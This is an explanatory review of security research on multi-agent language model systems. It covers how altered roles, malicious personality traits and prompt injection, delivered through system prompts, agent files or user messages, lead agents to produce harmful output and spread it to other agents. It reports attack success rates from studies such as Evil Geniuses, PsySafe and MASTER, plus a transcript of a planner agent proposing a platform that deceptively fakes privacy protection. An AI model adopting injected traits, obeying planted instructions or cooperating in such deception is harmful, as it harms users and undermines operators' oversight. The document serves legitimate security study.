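# How changed roles and personality traits compromise systems of language model agents

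## What are roles, traits and topologies, and who can change them?

A language model agent is a language model that follows written instructions to carry out a task, often with a memory and tools such as a web browser or code editor. A multi-agent system joins two or more agents whose outputs can affect one another. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of such systems, counts agents as separate participants if they exchange messages, share stored information, make decisions together or hand each other work, even if they all run on the same underlying model. Under this definition, a single agent that plans, criticises and checks its own answer in stages is not a multi-agent system.

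*Position* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2026) lists software engineering, robotics and scientific research among the current uses of systems of language model agents, and reports growing adoption in finance and medical triage. Operators divide the work by giving each agent a role, usually written in plain English. This makes the systems easy to build, but it also means that someone who can edit a few paragraphs of text can change what an agent does and, through its messages, what the other agents do.

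### A team of five agents

Suppose a librarian asks a system of agents for a web page with the town library's holiday opening hours. The request goes to the orchestrator, the agent that assigns tasks, routes messages and often assembles the final answer. A planner splits the job into steps, a researcher looks up the dates in the town's public notices, and a coder writes the page. A reviewer checks the page against the notices and reports mistakes. The orchestrator then returns the finished page to the librarian.

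A role is an agent's job in the group, with the tools and authority that go with it. For example, the coder can write files, while the researcher can only read the web. A persona is the character that the operator tells an agent to adopt, and a trait is a single disposition within that persona. The library might want its reviewer to behave like a fussy but courteous copy-editor. Fussiness and courtesy are separate traits, and the reviewer would keep its role if the operator deleted both. Trait injection means inserting text that makes an agent adopt traits its operator did not choose.

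Role, persona and traits are normally all set in the system prompt, the standing text that tells an agent how to behave. *RADAR* (2026), a paper on designing agent networks, divides an agent's input into a system prompt, which holds the role and the agent's accumulated state, and a user prompt, which holds the task, other agents' replies and any documents the agent has retrieved. In the library, the reviewer's system prompt makes it fussy, and its user prompt contains the coder's draft.

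*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar division and keeps the system prompt fixed while the agents exchange messages over repeated rounds. A trait in the system prompt therefore affects the agent in every round, but a trait that arrives in a message lasts only if the agent's memory or earlier answers preserve it, or if someone sends it again.

In practical use, much of this text is stored in ordinary files. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming tool, describes each helper agent as a text file with a header and a body. The header names the agent and can restrict its tools, and the body becomes the system prompt. The file can come from the user, a project folder that a whole team edits, an organisation's administrators or an installed plug-in. Claude Code picks up most edits within a few seconds and applies them the next time it delegates work to that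 agent. Anyone who can edit the file can change both the agent's instructions and its list of tools.

Other products divide the text differently. In CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, developers write a role, a goal and a backstory, so the job and the persona are in separate fields. For new projects, CrewAI recommends a separate file for every agent. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people host themselves, splits the text for a single agent across several files. NVIDIA's *Workspace Files* lists one for persona and tone, another for behavioural rules and safety guidelines, and others for identity and long-term memory, with a separate set for each agent.

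OpenClaw's documentation calls these files "user-editable". According to NVIDIA, a user can open them directly or ask the agent to update its persona. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, which describes a research group's deployment, says that these files supply an agent's identity and memory without hard-coding.

### Job, advertised identity and message label

Writers on agent security use "role" to mean several things, which an attacker would change in different ways. The most common meaning is the agent's assigned job. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, describe planners that break an objective into parts, executors that carry out actions and reviewers that validate the results. They also point out that an agent can have less authority than its job title implies. If one agent judges safety and a later agent acts, the judgement is only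 advice unless the later agent has to follow it. For example, a library's reviewer agent cannot keep a wrong page off the website if the coder can publish without its approval.

An advertised identity is what an agent tells others about itself. In Claude Code, for example, each agent file includes a short description, which the main agent uses to decide where to send a task. The full system prompt loads only when the chosen agent runs. Between organisations, the same purpose is served by an agent card, a machine-readable file in which an agent advertises its identity and skills to other agents. Someone can change either the description or the agent's instructions without changing the other, so the two may not match.

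"Role" can also mean the label (system, user or tool) that marks the source and authority of each piece of text in a model's input. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that the style of a passage often outweighs its label. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that current frontier models still mistake text from tools for text from the user. This is a weakness of single models and a different problem from a changed job or a false identity.

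### The system as a graph

The topology of a multi-agent system specifies which agents can send messages to which others. Researchers usually represent it as a directed graph, in which each agent is a node and an arrow from one agent to another means the first can send messages to the second. In the graph's adjacency matrix $A$, the entry $A_{ij}$ is 1 if agent $i$ can send to agent $j$, and 0 otherwise.

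Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MASTER*, and Yu and colleagues both follow this convention. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses the reverse, where a 1 means that agent $i$ receives from agent $j$. Readers comparing papers need to check which convention each one uses, because the same matrix describes messages flowing in opposite directions under the two.

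The library's agents are the planner (1), researcher (2), coder (3), reviewer (4) and orchestrator (5). Here, $A_{34} = 1$ means the coder can send its draft to the reviewer. If $A_{43} = 0$, the reviewer cannot send corrections directly back to the coder. Four layouts recur in the experiments, and the same five agents can be arranged in any of them.

| Layout | Links in the library team | Entries equal to 1 |
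|---|---|---|
| Chain | Planner to researcher to coder to reviewer to orchestrator | 4 |
| Star | Orchestrator to and from each of the other four, which have no links among themselves | 8 |
| Hierarchy | The star, plus two-way links between neighbours in the working order | 14 |
| Complete graph | Every agent to every other agent | 20 |

The table uses Zhu and colleagues' definition of a hierarchy, in which one agent is linked to all the others and the others are linked to their neighbours. Elsewhere, "hierarchy" often means a tree, in which work passes down through levels of managers. Hagag and colleagues call a fully connected layout a mesh. *Topological Structure Learning Should Be A Research Priority for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) classifies four existing frameworks by topology, with MetaGPT as a chain, AutoGen as a tree, CAMEL as a star and GPTSwarm as a complete graph.

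The matrix also determines what each agent reads. In the model that Zhu and colleagues use, the messages available to agent $i$ in round $t$ are

$$O_i^{(t)} = \bigcup_{j \neq i,\; A_{ji} = 1} R_j^{(t)},$$

where $R_j^{(t)}$ is the response of agent $j$. For the next round, agent $i$ combines these messages with the task, its own last response and its memory, and writes a new response. Zhu and colleagues start with one agent, and the rest stay idle until a message reaches them. Yu and colleagues have every agent answer the question first and then exchange answers. In either scheme, text can travel beyond an agent's direct contacts if the agents in between repeat it. The planner in the chain is four steps from the orchestrator; in the star it is one.

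Layout affects how far altered text spreads, but an attacker also cares about two things the matrix omits. The first is which agent holds the dangerous tools, so Yang and colleagues treat the placement of authority as a separate property of a system. The second is shared memory. MetaGPT, the standard example of a chain, manages its communication through a shared pool of messages, as He and colleagues note, so a diagram of the order in which agents work may not show everything an agent can read.

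### Prompt injection

Many attacks on roles and traits exploit a weakness that single models also have. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that developers join their own instructions and untrusted content in one prompt, then treat the model's response as if a firm boundary separated the two. Current language models enforce no such boundary. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* quotes the agency as saying that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection, an older attack on databases, can be.

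In the library, someone could carry out a prompt injection by hiding an order to the researcher in a public notice. The researcher needs the notice for its facts, but the model may treat the order as part of its task. He et al. observe that most existing frameworks let agents act on one another's messages without verification, so the injection could affect other agents too.

Prompt injection and trait injection overlap. Prompt injection is a way of getting hostile text into a model's input, while trait injection is defined by what the text is for. An attacker who makes the reviewer careless by editing its system prompt has injected a trait without prompt injection. If the attacker tries to do this through a message instead, the attack is both a prompt injection and a trait injection.

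### Four positions for an attacker

Yang and colleagues sort attackers by where they start: outside the system, at the user's keyboard, inside a member agent, or in the shared infrastructure. Their scheme does not single out role text, but how a system stores that text largely determines what each attacker could reach.

An outsider controls content or services outside the system, such as a web page or an external tool. In the library, this could be whoever posts the notices. The outsider's text enters the researcher's user prompt but does not change any system prompt, so it changes a trait only if the model follows it. Plug-ins are an exception because their authors can supply the entire system prompt of a new agent. For security reasons, Claude Code ignores three header fields in such agents, including the one that sets the permission mode, but it still loads the prompt.

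A user works through the interface that the operator provides, so the librarian can write only the request. The orchestrator may pass parts of that request to the other four agents, again as user-prompt text. Hagag and colleagues study an attacker in this position, who submits harmful requests but cannot alter the model's weights or the system's code. The user of a self-hosted agent such as OpenClaw has far more control, because they can also edit the persona. This is mostly harmless while the user and operator are the same person, but it matters much more once several people share the agent.

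The third position belongs to an attacker who controls one or more member agents and can rewrite their entire system prompts, including role, persona and traits. In this field, a compromised agent is one whose instructions or behaviour an attacker controls. A compromised agent $i$ cannot edit its neighbours' system prompts, but its messages enter the user prompt of every agent $j$ for which $A_{ij} = 1$. Yu and colleagues use this position in their experiments. They rewrite the attacking agents' system prompts, and the other agents encounter the attack only in the messages they receive. An outside agent admitted under a false agent card gives its attacker the same position.

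An infrastructure attacker controls parts that the whole group shares, such as the orchestrator, the message router, the stored memory or the monitoring software. How much role text the attacker can reach depends on the part. The router gives access to messages in transit, but not necessarily to any system prompt. An orchestrator that writes the other agents' instructions gives access to all of those instructions. Zhu and colleagues automate that step in their research framework, where a language model assigns roles and configurations to the entire team. Anyone who controlled that step could set every role at once.

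A colleague who can edit a shared folder of agent files does not fit neatly into any of the four positions. Infrastructure is the closest, because the folder serves everyone on the project, though editing it may require only ordinary access. Yang and colleagues warn that position alone does not determine what an attacker can do, and that a threat model must also state what the attacker controls and which security property is at stake.

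### How studies count success

Studies usually measure the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker reaches the goal. Each study defines success for itself, and the definition can change the rate considerably. Hagag and colleagues gave 100 harmful web-browsing tasks to a single agent running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The agent refused 75 while planning and one more after it had started. It took some harmful action without finishing in 14 cases and completed the harmful task in 10. The success rate is 10% if only completed tasks count and 24% if any harmful action counts, which is why Hagag and colleagues report the four outcomes separately.

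Comparing studies is harder still. Yang and colleagues examined 44 works evaluating the security of multi-agent systems and found that 13 calculated their own attack success rates, with different units and conditions for success. One study may count runs of the whole system while another counts agents or messages, so a 60% rate in each could describe different events. Yu and colleagues instead measure the effect of false information by how far the accuracy of the uncompromised agents falls.

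Evaluators also have to decide whether each trial succeeded. For harmful text, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an output is harmful or an attack succeeded. Harmful code allows a firmer test because an evaluator can run it and see what it does, as He and colleagues suggest. Hagag and colleagues used a Llama model to judge the browsing tasks and GPT-4.1 to judge the desktop and coding tasks, then had a language model look for scoring errors. An LLM judge can misclassify an output, so a success rate based on its decisions reflects the judge's mistakes as well as the agents'.

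## What happens when agents are given malicious personality traits?

In the first experiments that put malicious traits in agents' instructions, the agents produced harmful work even when the user had asked for something harmless. Most of the evidence comes from two papers, from November 2023 and January 2024. Both relied mainly on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, so their percentages may not hold for current systems.

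### A software company with altered staff

In *Evil Geniuses*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2023) attacked three frameworks: CAMEL (two agents), MetaGPT (five) and ChatDev (seven). They focused mainly on ChatDev, which imitates a software company where executives direct a programmer and a reviewer.

ChatDev's role text consists of a description of the whole company and a role for each agent. In these experiments, the attacker could rewrite either one before work began. A system-level attack changed the company description, while an agent-level attack changed the personality of individual agents but left their jobs intact so that the team could still function.

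Tian and colleagues used a separate team of language model agents to generate the altered roles. Their own test set contained 72 harmful requests in 12 categories, including financial crime and malicious code. They measured success in three ways. The loosest measure counted any answer except an explicit refusal, a stricter one required some harmful content, and the strictest required a fully detailed harmful answer.

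On ChatDev, the system-level attack avoided refusal on 97.22% of the requests and the agent-level attack on 93.06%. Fully harmful answers were much rarer, at 43.06% for the system-level attack and 27.78% for the agent-level one. Tian and colleagues infer that a company designed to be harmful leads its staff to behave harmfully. On a single model, which attack avoided refusal more often depended on how many times its text had been rewritten. At first, system-level text avoided refusal on 45.96% of the requests in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts, and agent-level text on 39.62%. After repeated rewriting, agent-level text avoided refusal on 97.50% and system-level text on 88.65%.

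They also compared groups with single models, using a simpler, hand-written attack on the system-level text. GPT-3.5 alone gave fully harmful answers to 15.28% of the 72 requests, while ChatDev running on GPT-3.5 did so for 40.28%. Part of this gap may come from the experiment's rules, which gave a single agent five steps to produce a harmful answer and a group ten.

*Evil Geniuses* cannot show the effect of personality alone, because the altered roles also permitted agents to answer dangerous requests, and every request was dangerous. Under those conditions, a malicious persona acts as an ordinary jailbreak, meaning text that gets a model to disregard its safety training. A fairer test of personality would give the altered agents harmless tasks.

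### Harmless tasks and two measures of danger

In *PsySafe*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested agents with malicious personality traits in four frameworks, CAMEL, AutoGen, MetaGPT and AutoGPT. The 859 tasks consisted of 200 harmless ones, half coding and half general instructions, and 659 dangerous ones in 13 categories such as malware and fraud. In AutoGen, a planner and an assistant took turns for three rounds. CAMEL also ran for three rounds, while MetaGPT and AutoGPT ran for one. AutoGPT is a questionable inclusion because Zhang and colleagues describe it as a single-agent system and treated two stages of its pipeline as separate agents.

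The attack text described a character with malicious traits, based on the negative side of six dimensions of human morality, and instructed the agent to behave accordingly. For dangerous tasks, it also included invented dialogue that disguised the request. Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker who could write only the user's input, one who could edit system prompts, and one who could do both. Their highest figures mostly come from the combined attack, which requires much more access than sending a single hostile message.

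To describe the results, Zhang and colleagues introduced two rates. Let $f(b) = 1$ if a judge considers a piece of behaviour $b$ dangerous, and 0 otherwise. Let $b_{p,r}^{(i)}$ be what agent $i$ does on task $p$ in round $r$, with $N$ agents and a set of tasks $P$. The joint danger rate for a round is the share of tasks on which every agent acts dangerously in that round:

$$\text{JDR}(r) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \prod_{i=1}^{N} f\left(b_{p,r}^{(i)}\right).$$

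The process danger rate is the share of tasks on which any agent acts dangerously at any point:

$$\text{PDR} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \max_{i,r} f\left(b_{p,r}^{(i)}\right).$$

The appendix to *PsySafe* defines process danger for each round, but the paper reports one figure for the whole run, as in this formula.

Suppose the planner in the library team proposes a page that deceives visitors, and the other four agents refuse to build it. The run counts as process danger, even if the planner then withdraws the idea. It counts as joint danger only if all five agents act dangerously in the same round, which is harder to reach in a larger group. If each agent independently acted dangerously 70% of the time, both agents in a group of two would do so in 49% of rounds, but all five agents in a group of five would do so in only 17%. It is therefore risky to compare joint danger rates between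 frameworks with different numbers of agents.

GPT-3.5 Turbo judged whether behaviour was dangerous. One human evaluator rechecked a set of AutoGen runs and found slightly more danger than the model did. On harmless tasks, the evaluator put first-round joint danger at 55.0%, compared with the model's 50.0%. The model's errors therefore do not seem to have inflated these rates, though only one person checked them.

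### From harmless requests to harmful output

The table gives the rates with no attack and with the combined attack. The joint danger figures are for the first round.

| Framework | Process danger, harmless tasks | Joint danger, harmless tasks | Process danger, dangerous tasks | Joint danger, dangerous tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL | 5.6% to 98.0% | 0.0% to 40.3% | 16.0% to 96.8% | 0.3% to 32.3% |
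| AutoGen | 2.0% to 100.0% | 0.0% to 51.0% | 31.2% to 97.7% | 2.5% to 13.6% |
| MetaGPT | 0.0% to 57.0% | 0.0% to 2.1% | 14.7% to 80.8% | 2.3% to 33.4% |
| AutoGPT | 0.0% to 94.9% | 0.0% to 66.8% | 3.6% to 95.3% | 0.2% to 73.6% |

On harmless tasks in AutoGen, at least one agent did something dangerous in every run. The share of runs in which both agents did so fell from about half in round one to 43.8% in round two and 41.3% in round three. Zhang and colleagues call this decline self-reflection and suggest that dangerous material builds up in the agents' memory until it triggers the model's safety training.

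One transcript shows how an agent can interrupt an attack. The task was to build a platform on which historians could share animations. The planner proposed a platform that would only pretend to protect its users' privacy, and the assistant refused to help. The planner accepted the refusal, so a real user would have received no harmful product. The exchange counts as process danger because the planner made a dangerous proposal, but not as joint danger because the assistant refused.

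MetaGPT was much safer on harmless tasks, with process danger of 57.0% and joint danger of 2.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its agents alternating reasoning with action, but they did not test whether the rates rose without that alternation. MetaGPT also differed in running for a single round, and Zhang and colleagues scored only the planning documents from its first three agents. On dangerous tasks its joint danger reached 33.4%, well above AutoGen's 13.6%, so its design did not protect it in general.

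In AutoGen, the attack produced more joint danger on harmless tasks than on dangerous ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an openly dangerous task triggers the model's refusals, while a harmless one does not. The results for AutoGen and, less strongly, CAMEL fit this explanation, but MetaGPT and AutoGPT showed the opposite pattern.

One dangerous agent is enough to produce process danger in *PsySafe*, so this measure cannot prove that malicious behaviour spreads between agents. The combined attack also left no clean agents to observe in AutoGen, since both agents read the user's input. Later readers have also taken *PsySafe* as evidence of such spread. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites process danger of 98–100% on harmless tasks as proof that agents outside the attack follow a compromised one.

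CAMEL offers a better test because its two main agents do not read the user's text directly. An attacker who writes only the user's input reaches them through another agent. Under this attack, some agent misbehaved in nearly every harmless task (94.9% process danger), but the whole group rarely did (2.0% joint danger in round one). Joint danger rose to 40.3% only when the attacker also edited system prompts.

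### Which part of the attack did the work?

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the attack text one at a time, using AutoGen and a smaller set of 60 harmless and 65 dangerous tasks. With the full text, process danger on harmless tasks was 100%. Without the personality traits, it fell to 3.3%, or two tasks in 60, and joint danger fell to zero. A popular jailbreak used by itself gave 0%.

This is good evidence that the traits mattered on harmless tasks, but the comparison with the jailbreak is a little unfair. A jailbreak is meant to make a model comply with a harmful request, and these requests were harmless. On dangerous tasks, the jailbreak alone produced process danger of 40.0%, close to the 38.5% from the attack without traits. The full attack reached 98.4%.

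The instruction to follow the traits also mattered, mainly for joint danger. When Zhang and colleagues removed it but kept the traits, process danger on harmless tasks was still 85.0%, while joint danger in round one dropped from 50.0% to 1.6%. The traits alone were usually enough to make one agent misbehave, but both agents rarely misbehaved in the same round without the explicit instruction. A stricter experiment would also have replaced the malicious traits with neutral ones of the same length, to separate the effect of malice from that of a long, unusual prompt.

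Zhang and colleagues also claim that altering traits in the system prompt significantly raises joint danger, but their comparison of attack positions, on the same smaller set of tasks, only partly supports this.

| Tasks | Where the attack text went | Process danger | Joint danger, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | User's input | 100.0% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 15.0% |
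| Harmless | System prompts | 100.0% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 21.6% |
| Harmless | Both | 100.0% | 50.0% | 46.6% | 45.0% |
| Dangerous | User's input | 73.6% | 13.1% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Dangerous | System prompts | 90.7% | 4.6% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Dangerous | Both | 98.4% | 38.4% | 27.7% | 21.5% |

Altered system prompts raised joint danger on harmless tasks, where AutoGen's rate without an attack was zero. But they were less effective than the same kind of text in the user's input in the first round on both sets of tasks, and clearly more effective only in the third round on harmless tasks (21.6% versus 15.0%). In later rounds on dangerous tasks, the two differed by half a percentage point, which is less than one task in 65.

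The third-round figure is consistent with the system prompt applying in every round, but sixty tasks on one framework are too few to establish that its effect lasts longer. The result for combined attacks is firmer, because attacking both places led to more joint danger than attacking either one alone, in every round and on both sets of tasks.

### Do the agents' test scores predict what they do?

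Zhang and colleagues also gave the agents a personality test for the "dark triad", psychologists' term for three antisocial traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The agent answers whether each of 12 statements about such tendencies describes it definitely (9 points), somewhat (5) or not at all (1), so totals run from 12 to 108.

Agents' test scores rose sharply under attack. AutoGen's agents averaged about 33 on harmless tasks with no attack and about 82 with the combined attack. Across the four frameworks, agents' scores correlated with the danger of their behaviour at 0.41, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the test can indicate how safely an agent will act, and they built one of their defences on it.

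A correlation of 0.41 is moderate. Squaring it gives about 0.17, so the scores account for roughly a sixth of the variation in behaviour. Even this may overstate how well the scores predict behaviour, because the attack text could both raise an agent's score and make the agent behave dangerously. The scores could then correlate with danger only because they reflect which agents received the text.

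Some of the average test scores would have led an operator to worry about the wrong system. When the attacker used only the user's input, MetaGPT's agents scored about 60 on harmless tasks, yet process danger was 2.6%. Under the same kind of attack, AutoGen's agents scored about 32 on dangerous tasks, barely above their normal 31, but process danger was 76.9%.

Zhang and colleagues ran the combined attack on ten models, using AutoGen and the smaller task set. Seven averaged above 97 out of a maximum of 108 on harmless tasks, but they behaved very differently from one another.

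| Model | Average test score | Process danger | Joint danger, round 1 | Joint danger, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 97.4 | 95.0% | 41.7% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 98.6 | 100.0% | 61.6% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99.3 | 83.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 100.0 | 93.3% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| InternLM 20B | 100.6 | 78.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 103.3 | 63.3% | 6.6% | 8.3% |
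| Vicuna 13B | 107.4 | 98.3% | 76.6% | 90.0% |

Across models, a high score on the test gave little idea of whether a group would act dangerously together. Vicuna has both the highest score and the highest rate of joint danger, but Llama 2 13B has the second-highest score and one of the lowest rates. GPT-4 Turbo and the older GPT-4 differ by less than one point on the test but by more than 60 percentage points in first-round joint danger. The test might still help to compare agents that run on the same model.

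### A disposition, or obedience to the prompt?

One explanation for these results is that the test measures how well a model follows its instructions. An agent whose system prompt describes it as deceitful can agree with a statement about its own deceit just by repeating the description, without having any lasting tendency to deceive.

An experiment in which Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the text fits this reading fairly well. When they removed the instruction to follow the traits but left the traits in the prompt, the average score on harmless tasks fell from 85 to 59. But joint danger also fell, so the instruction affected the agents' actions as well as their answers. If the test measures obedience, that obedience can be dangerous in an agent with malicious instructions.

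Newer models also change how they rate themselves on dark triad traits depending on the setting. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) compared models' ordinary self-assessments with their answers in job and legal settings that called for a good or bad impression. The answers generally moved in the expected direction, but the size of the change varied by model and trait. Mistral Large 3 rated itself fairly high on psychopathy in its ordinary self-assessment, but much lower in both settings that called for a good impression.

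More broadly, researchers dispute whether any personality test of a language model predicts its behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) tested 12 open models and found that their personality profiles, though coherent, did not predict their choices in behavioural tasks. One possible objection is that the tests are at fault, since broad personality traits only weakly predict specific acts in people too.

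Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, took up this objection by testing 11 models on four tasks covering risk-taking, honesty, implicit bias and sycophancy (the tendency to go along with others). They compared the Big Five, a standard test of broad traits such as agreeableness, with questions about what the model intended to do in each task. Within one conversation, the task-specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people, with an average correlation of 0.40 excluding implicit bias. The Big Five predicted almost nothing.

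Kocielnik and colleagues then put the questions and the task in separate conversations, which is closer to how an operator would use a test. Only two of the 11 models still showed a clear positive relationship between their answers and their behavior. For sycophancy, the correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07, which suggests that the earlier match arose because the model could see its own answers while it worked. For honesty, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, so some self-descriptions seem to reflect more than the current conversation.

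They also gave the models 30 different personas. This made self-descriptions more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but it did not restore the link between self-descriptions and behaviour in any of the nine models that lacked one. The personas were ordinary characters, so the result does not contradict the 2024 finding that malicious traits changed what agents did. It suggests that a persona can change how an agent describes itself without changing its actions to match, and a test that relies on self-descriptions would miss the mismatch.

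Tests designed for language models have not solved the problem. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about habits peculiar to these models, such as refusing reasonable requests. When 151 people rated samples of the models' behaviour, their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the models' self-reports. On one factor, responsiveness, the self-reports correlated much more strongly with LLM judges' ratings (0.53) than with people's (0.18). The same caution applies to the correlation of 0.41 that Zhang and colleagues found, which also compares self-reports with an LLM judge's verdicts. They had people check the danger rates but not the correlation.

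Researchers can also create antisocial traits without writing a persona, so there is no persona text that the model might simply be obeying. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) strengthened internal features linked to the dark triad in Llama-3.3-70B and tested self-reports and behaviour separately. The model became exploitative without becoming deceptive. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) used fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of examples. Models altered in either way are better for testing whether a model has a real disposition, but someone who can only edit role text could not make these changes.

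### Newer models and mixed groups

Recent models portray villains less faithfully than they portray good characters. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had then-current models play 800 fictional characters, and LLM raters scored how faithful each portrayal was. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains. Models had the most trouble with deceitful and manipulative characters, and often made them crudely aggressive instead. This is some reason to expect that today's models would adopt the traits from the 2024 experiments less fully. But a model that portrays a manipulator poorly may still cause harm, and the study did not measure safety.

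Persona text still weakens safety in single models. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used system prompts to give four models 25 personas, some based on the dark triad, and then sent the models harmful requests. The average rate of unsafe answers ranged from 17.3% for Llama-3.1-8B to 31.6% for Gemma-3-27B. Without a persona, the Llama model gave unsafe answers 3.3% of the time. The averages include neutral and well-meaning personas, so they do not show the effect of malicious personas alone.

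Li and colleagues also found that a persona's wording did not reliably predict its danger when they imposed it through activation steering, which changes the model's internal activations directly. On Llama-3.1-8B, a conscientious and agreeable persona was among the safest in the system prompt but the most dangerous under steering, with 81.8% unsafe answers. An operator who screens role text for sinister adjectives would miss this, though an attacker would need access to the model's internals to exploit it.

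Even mild traits can have some effect on agents. *The Shadow Self* (2026) compared cautious or public-spirited personas with self-interested or risk-tolerant ones. None of the personas mentioned harm. On the paper's main measure, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 17.62% for the cautious or public-spirited personas and 21.75% for the others. The widest gap, 8.75 percentage points, was between risk-averse and risk-tolerant agents. These differences are far smaller than those in the 2024 experiments, as one would expect from personas that neither describe malice nor order the agent to act on it.

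The closest recent experiment on groups is by Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*. Three agents played five-round games in which each could cooperate with or betray the others, and they talked between rounds. In some games, all three had a default persona. In others, one was default, one benevolent and one malicious, as if an attacker controlled a single member of the group. Chang and colleagues asked the default agent yes-or-no personality questions before and after play and scored each trait from 0 to 1. The default agent's system prompt never changed, so any shift in its traits came from the game and the other players.

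The results depended heavily on the model. In Llama-3.3-70B, the default agent's psychopathy score rose by 0.17 after games among default players and by 0.35 after games with the mixed group. In DeepSeek-V3.2, the rises were 0.09 and 0.16. The scores of gpt-oss-120b and Qwen2.5-72B barely changed in either setting. Competition alone accounted for about half of the mixed-group rise in Llama and DeepSeek. The rest may not be due to the malicious player alone, because the mixed group also included a benevolent player.

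Chang and colleagues interpret the rise as misalignment spreading from agent to agent, but the default agent may have been answering in keeping with a game full of betrayal. Its self-reports were taken while the record of the game was still in its context, and Kocielnik and colleagues' results on sycophancy show how strongly material in the same conversation can shape a model's behaviour. Giving the agent a harmless task in a fresh conversation would show whether the change lasts.

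## Can an ordinary user change agents' traits without access to their settings?

Most of the strongest attacks in the previous section required access to agents' role text. Zhu and colleagues tested a weaker attacker, an ordinary user who can only talk to the system. In their 2025 simulations, this user got nearly every agent in a group to produce harmful output when the agents ran on some models, but fewer than a third when they ran on the most resistant one.

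### An attacker who only converses

The attacker in *MASTER* sends messages through the same channel as any other user and reads the replies, but cannot edit a system prompt, change the links between agents or alter the underlying model. In the library, the attacker would be the librarian who types the request for a web page.

The attack has three stages. The attacker first learns the agents' roles and which agents exchange messages, then injects malicious traits that suit the system's field of work. Finally, the attacker activates the traits, and the agents switch to a harmful version of their task.

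Zhu and colleagues write that, after enough rounds of the first stage, every agent accurately reports its role and neighbours. They give no error rate for this stage on an undefended system, so it is hard to know how often an attacker would start with wrong information about the group.

Traits injected this way last only as long as the conversation or the agents' memory preserves them. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether the traits would carry over to a new conversation or affect a different user. In their experiments the attacker was the only user, so any harmful output went back to the person who asked for it. The attack would threaten other people if the agents shared memory between users or could act on the outside world.

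### The simulated teams

Zhu and colleagues wrote ten descriptions of systems for each of 25 subdomains across seven fields, including education, healthcare and data management. A language model then chose a layout for each system and assigned the roles. Every system had five agents, and the same position in the layout always received the user's message first. The agents exchanged messages for eight rounds, which was enough for text to reach all five even when they were connected in a chain.

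In one example, the system was a software company with a project manager, a business analyst, a developer, a quality tester and a designer. Under attack, each agent contributed the part of the harmful task that matched its job.

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, an agent activated by a neighbour's message also receives the user's original text, so it reads the attacker's words directly. When an agent turns harmful, the experiments therefore do not show whether the neighbour influenced it or the user's text would have worked on it anyway.

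In many real systems, users have less direct access to the agents. In the library, the orchestrator might pass the coder only a short instruction in its own words. Zhang and colleagues' earlier results suggest that this limits the user's influence, since traits in the user's input rarely corrupted the whole group in CAMEL, where the text had to pass through another agent first. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning*, likewise found that attacks designed for single agents are far less effective on groups whose members may not deal directly with the user, although an attack designed for groups did much better.

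### What counts as success

An LLM judge decided whether the attack had worked, but Zhu and colleagues define the attack success rate in two ways. In the main text, it is the share of dialogues in which the attack succeeds. In an appendix, it is the share of agents that produce harmful output in a given round:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(a_i),$$

where $N$ is the number of agents and $f(a_i)$ is 1 if the judge considers agent $i$'s output harmful, and 0 otherwise.

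The results fit the appendix better. Only the starting agent is active in round one, so at most one of the five agents can produce harmful output, and no model's rate exceeds 20% in that round. On this reading, a final rate of 77.1% means that about 3.9 of the five agents, on average, produced harmful output in the last round.

The average share of harmful agents differs from both danger rates in *PsySafe*. In any one round, it is at least the share of runs in which all five agents misbehave and at most the share in which one or more do. An average of 40% could mean that two agents misbehaved in every run, or that all five misbehaved in 40% of runs and none did in the rest. An operator would want to know which, because a single harmful agent may be enough to spoil the final product.

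Zhu and colleagues also introduced two scores to describe the kind of harm. Role consistency measures how well an agent stays in its corrupted role, which combines its original job with the injected traits. The other score measures harmful cooperation with neighbouring agents. An LLM judge assigns both scores, apparently out of 100.

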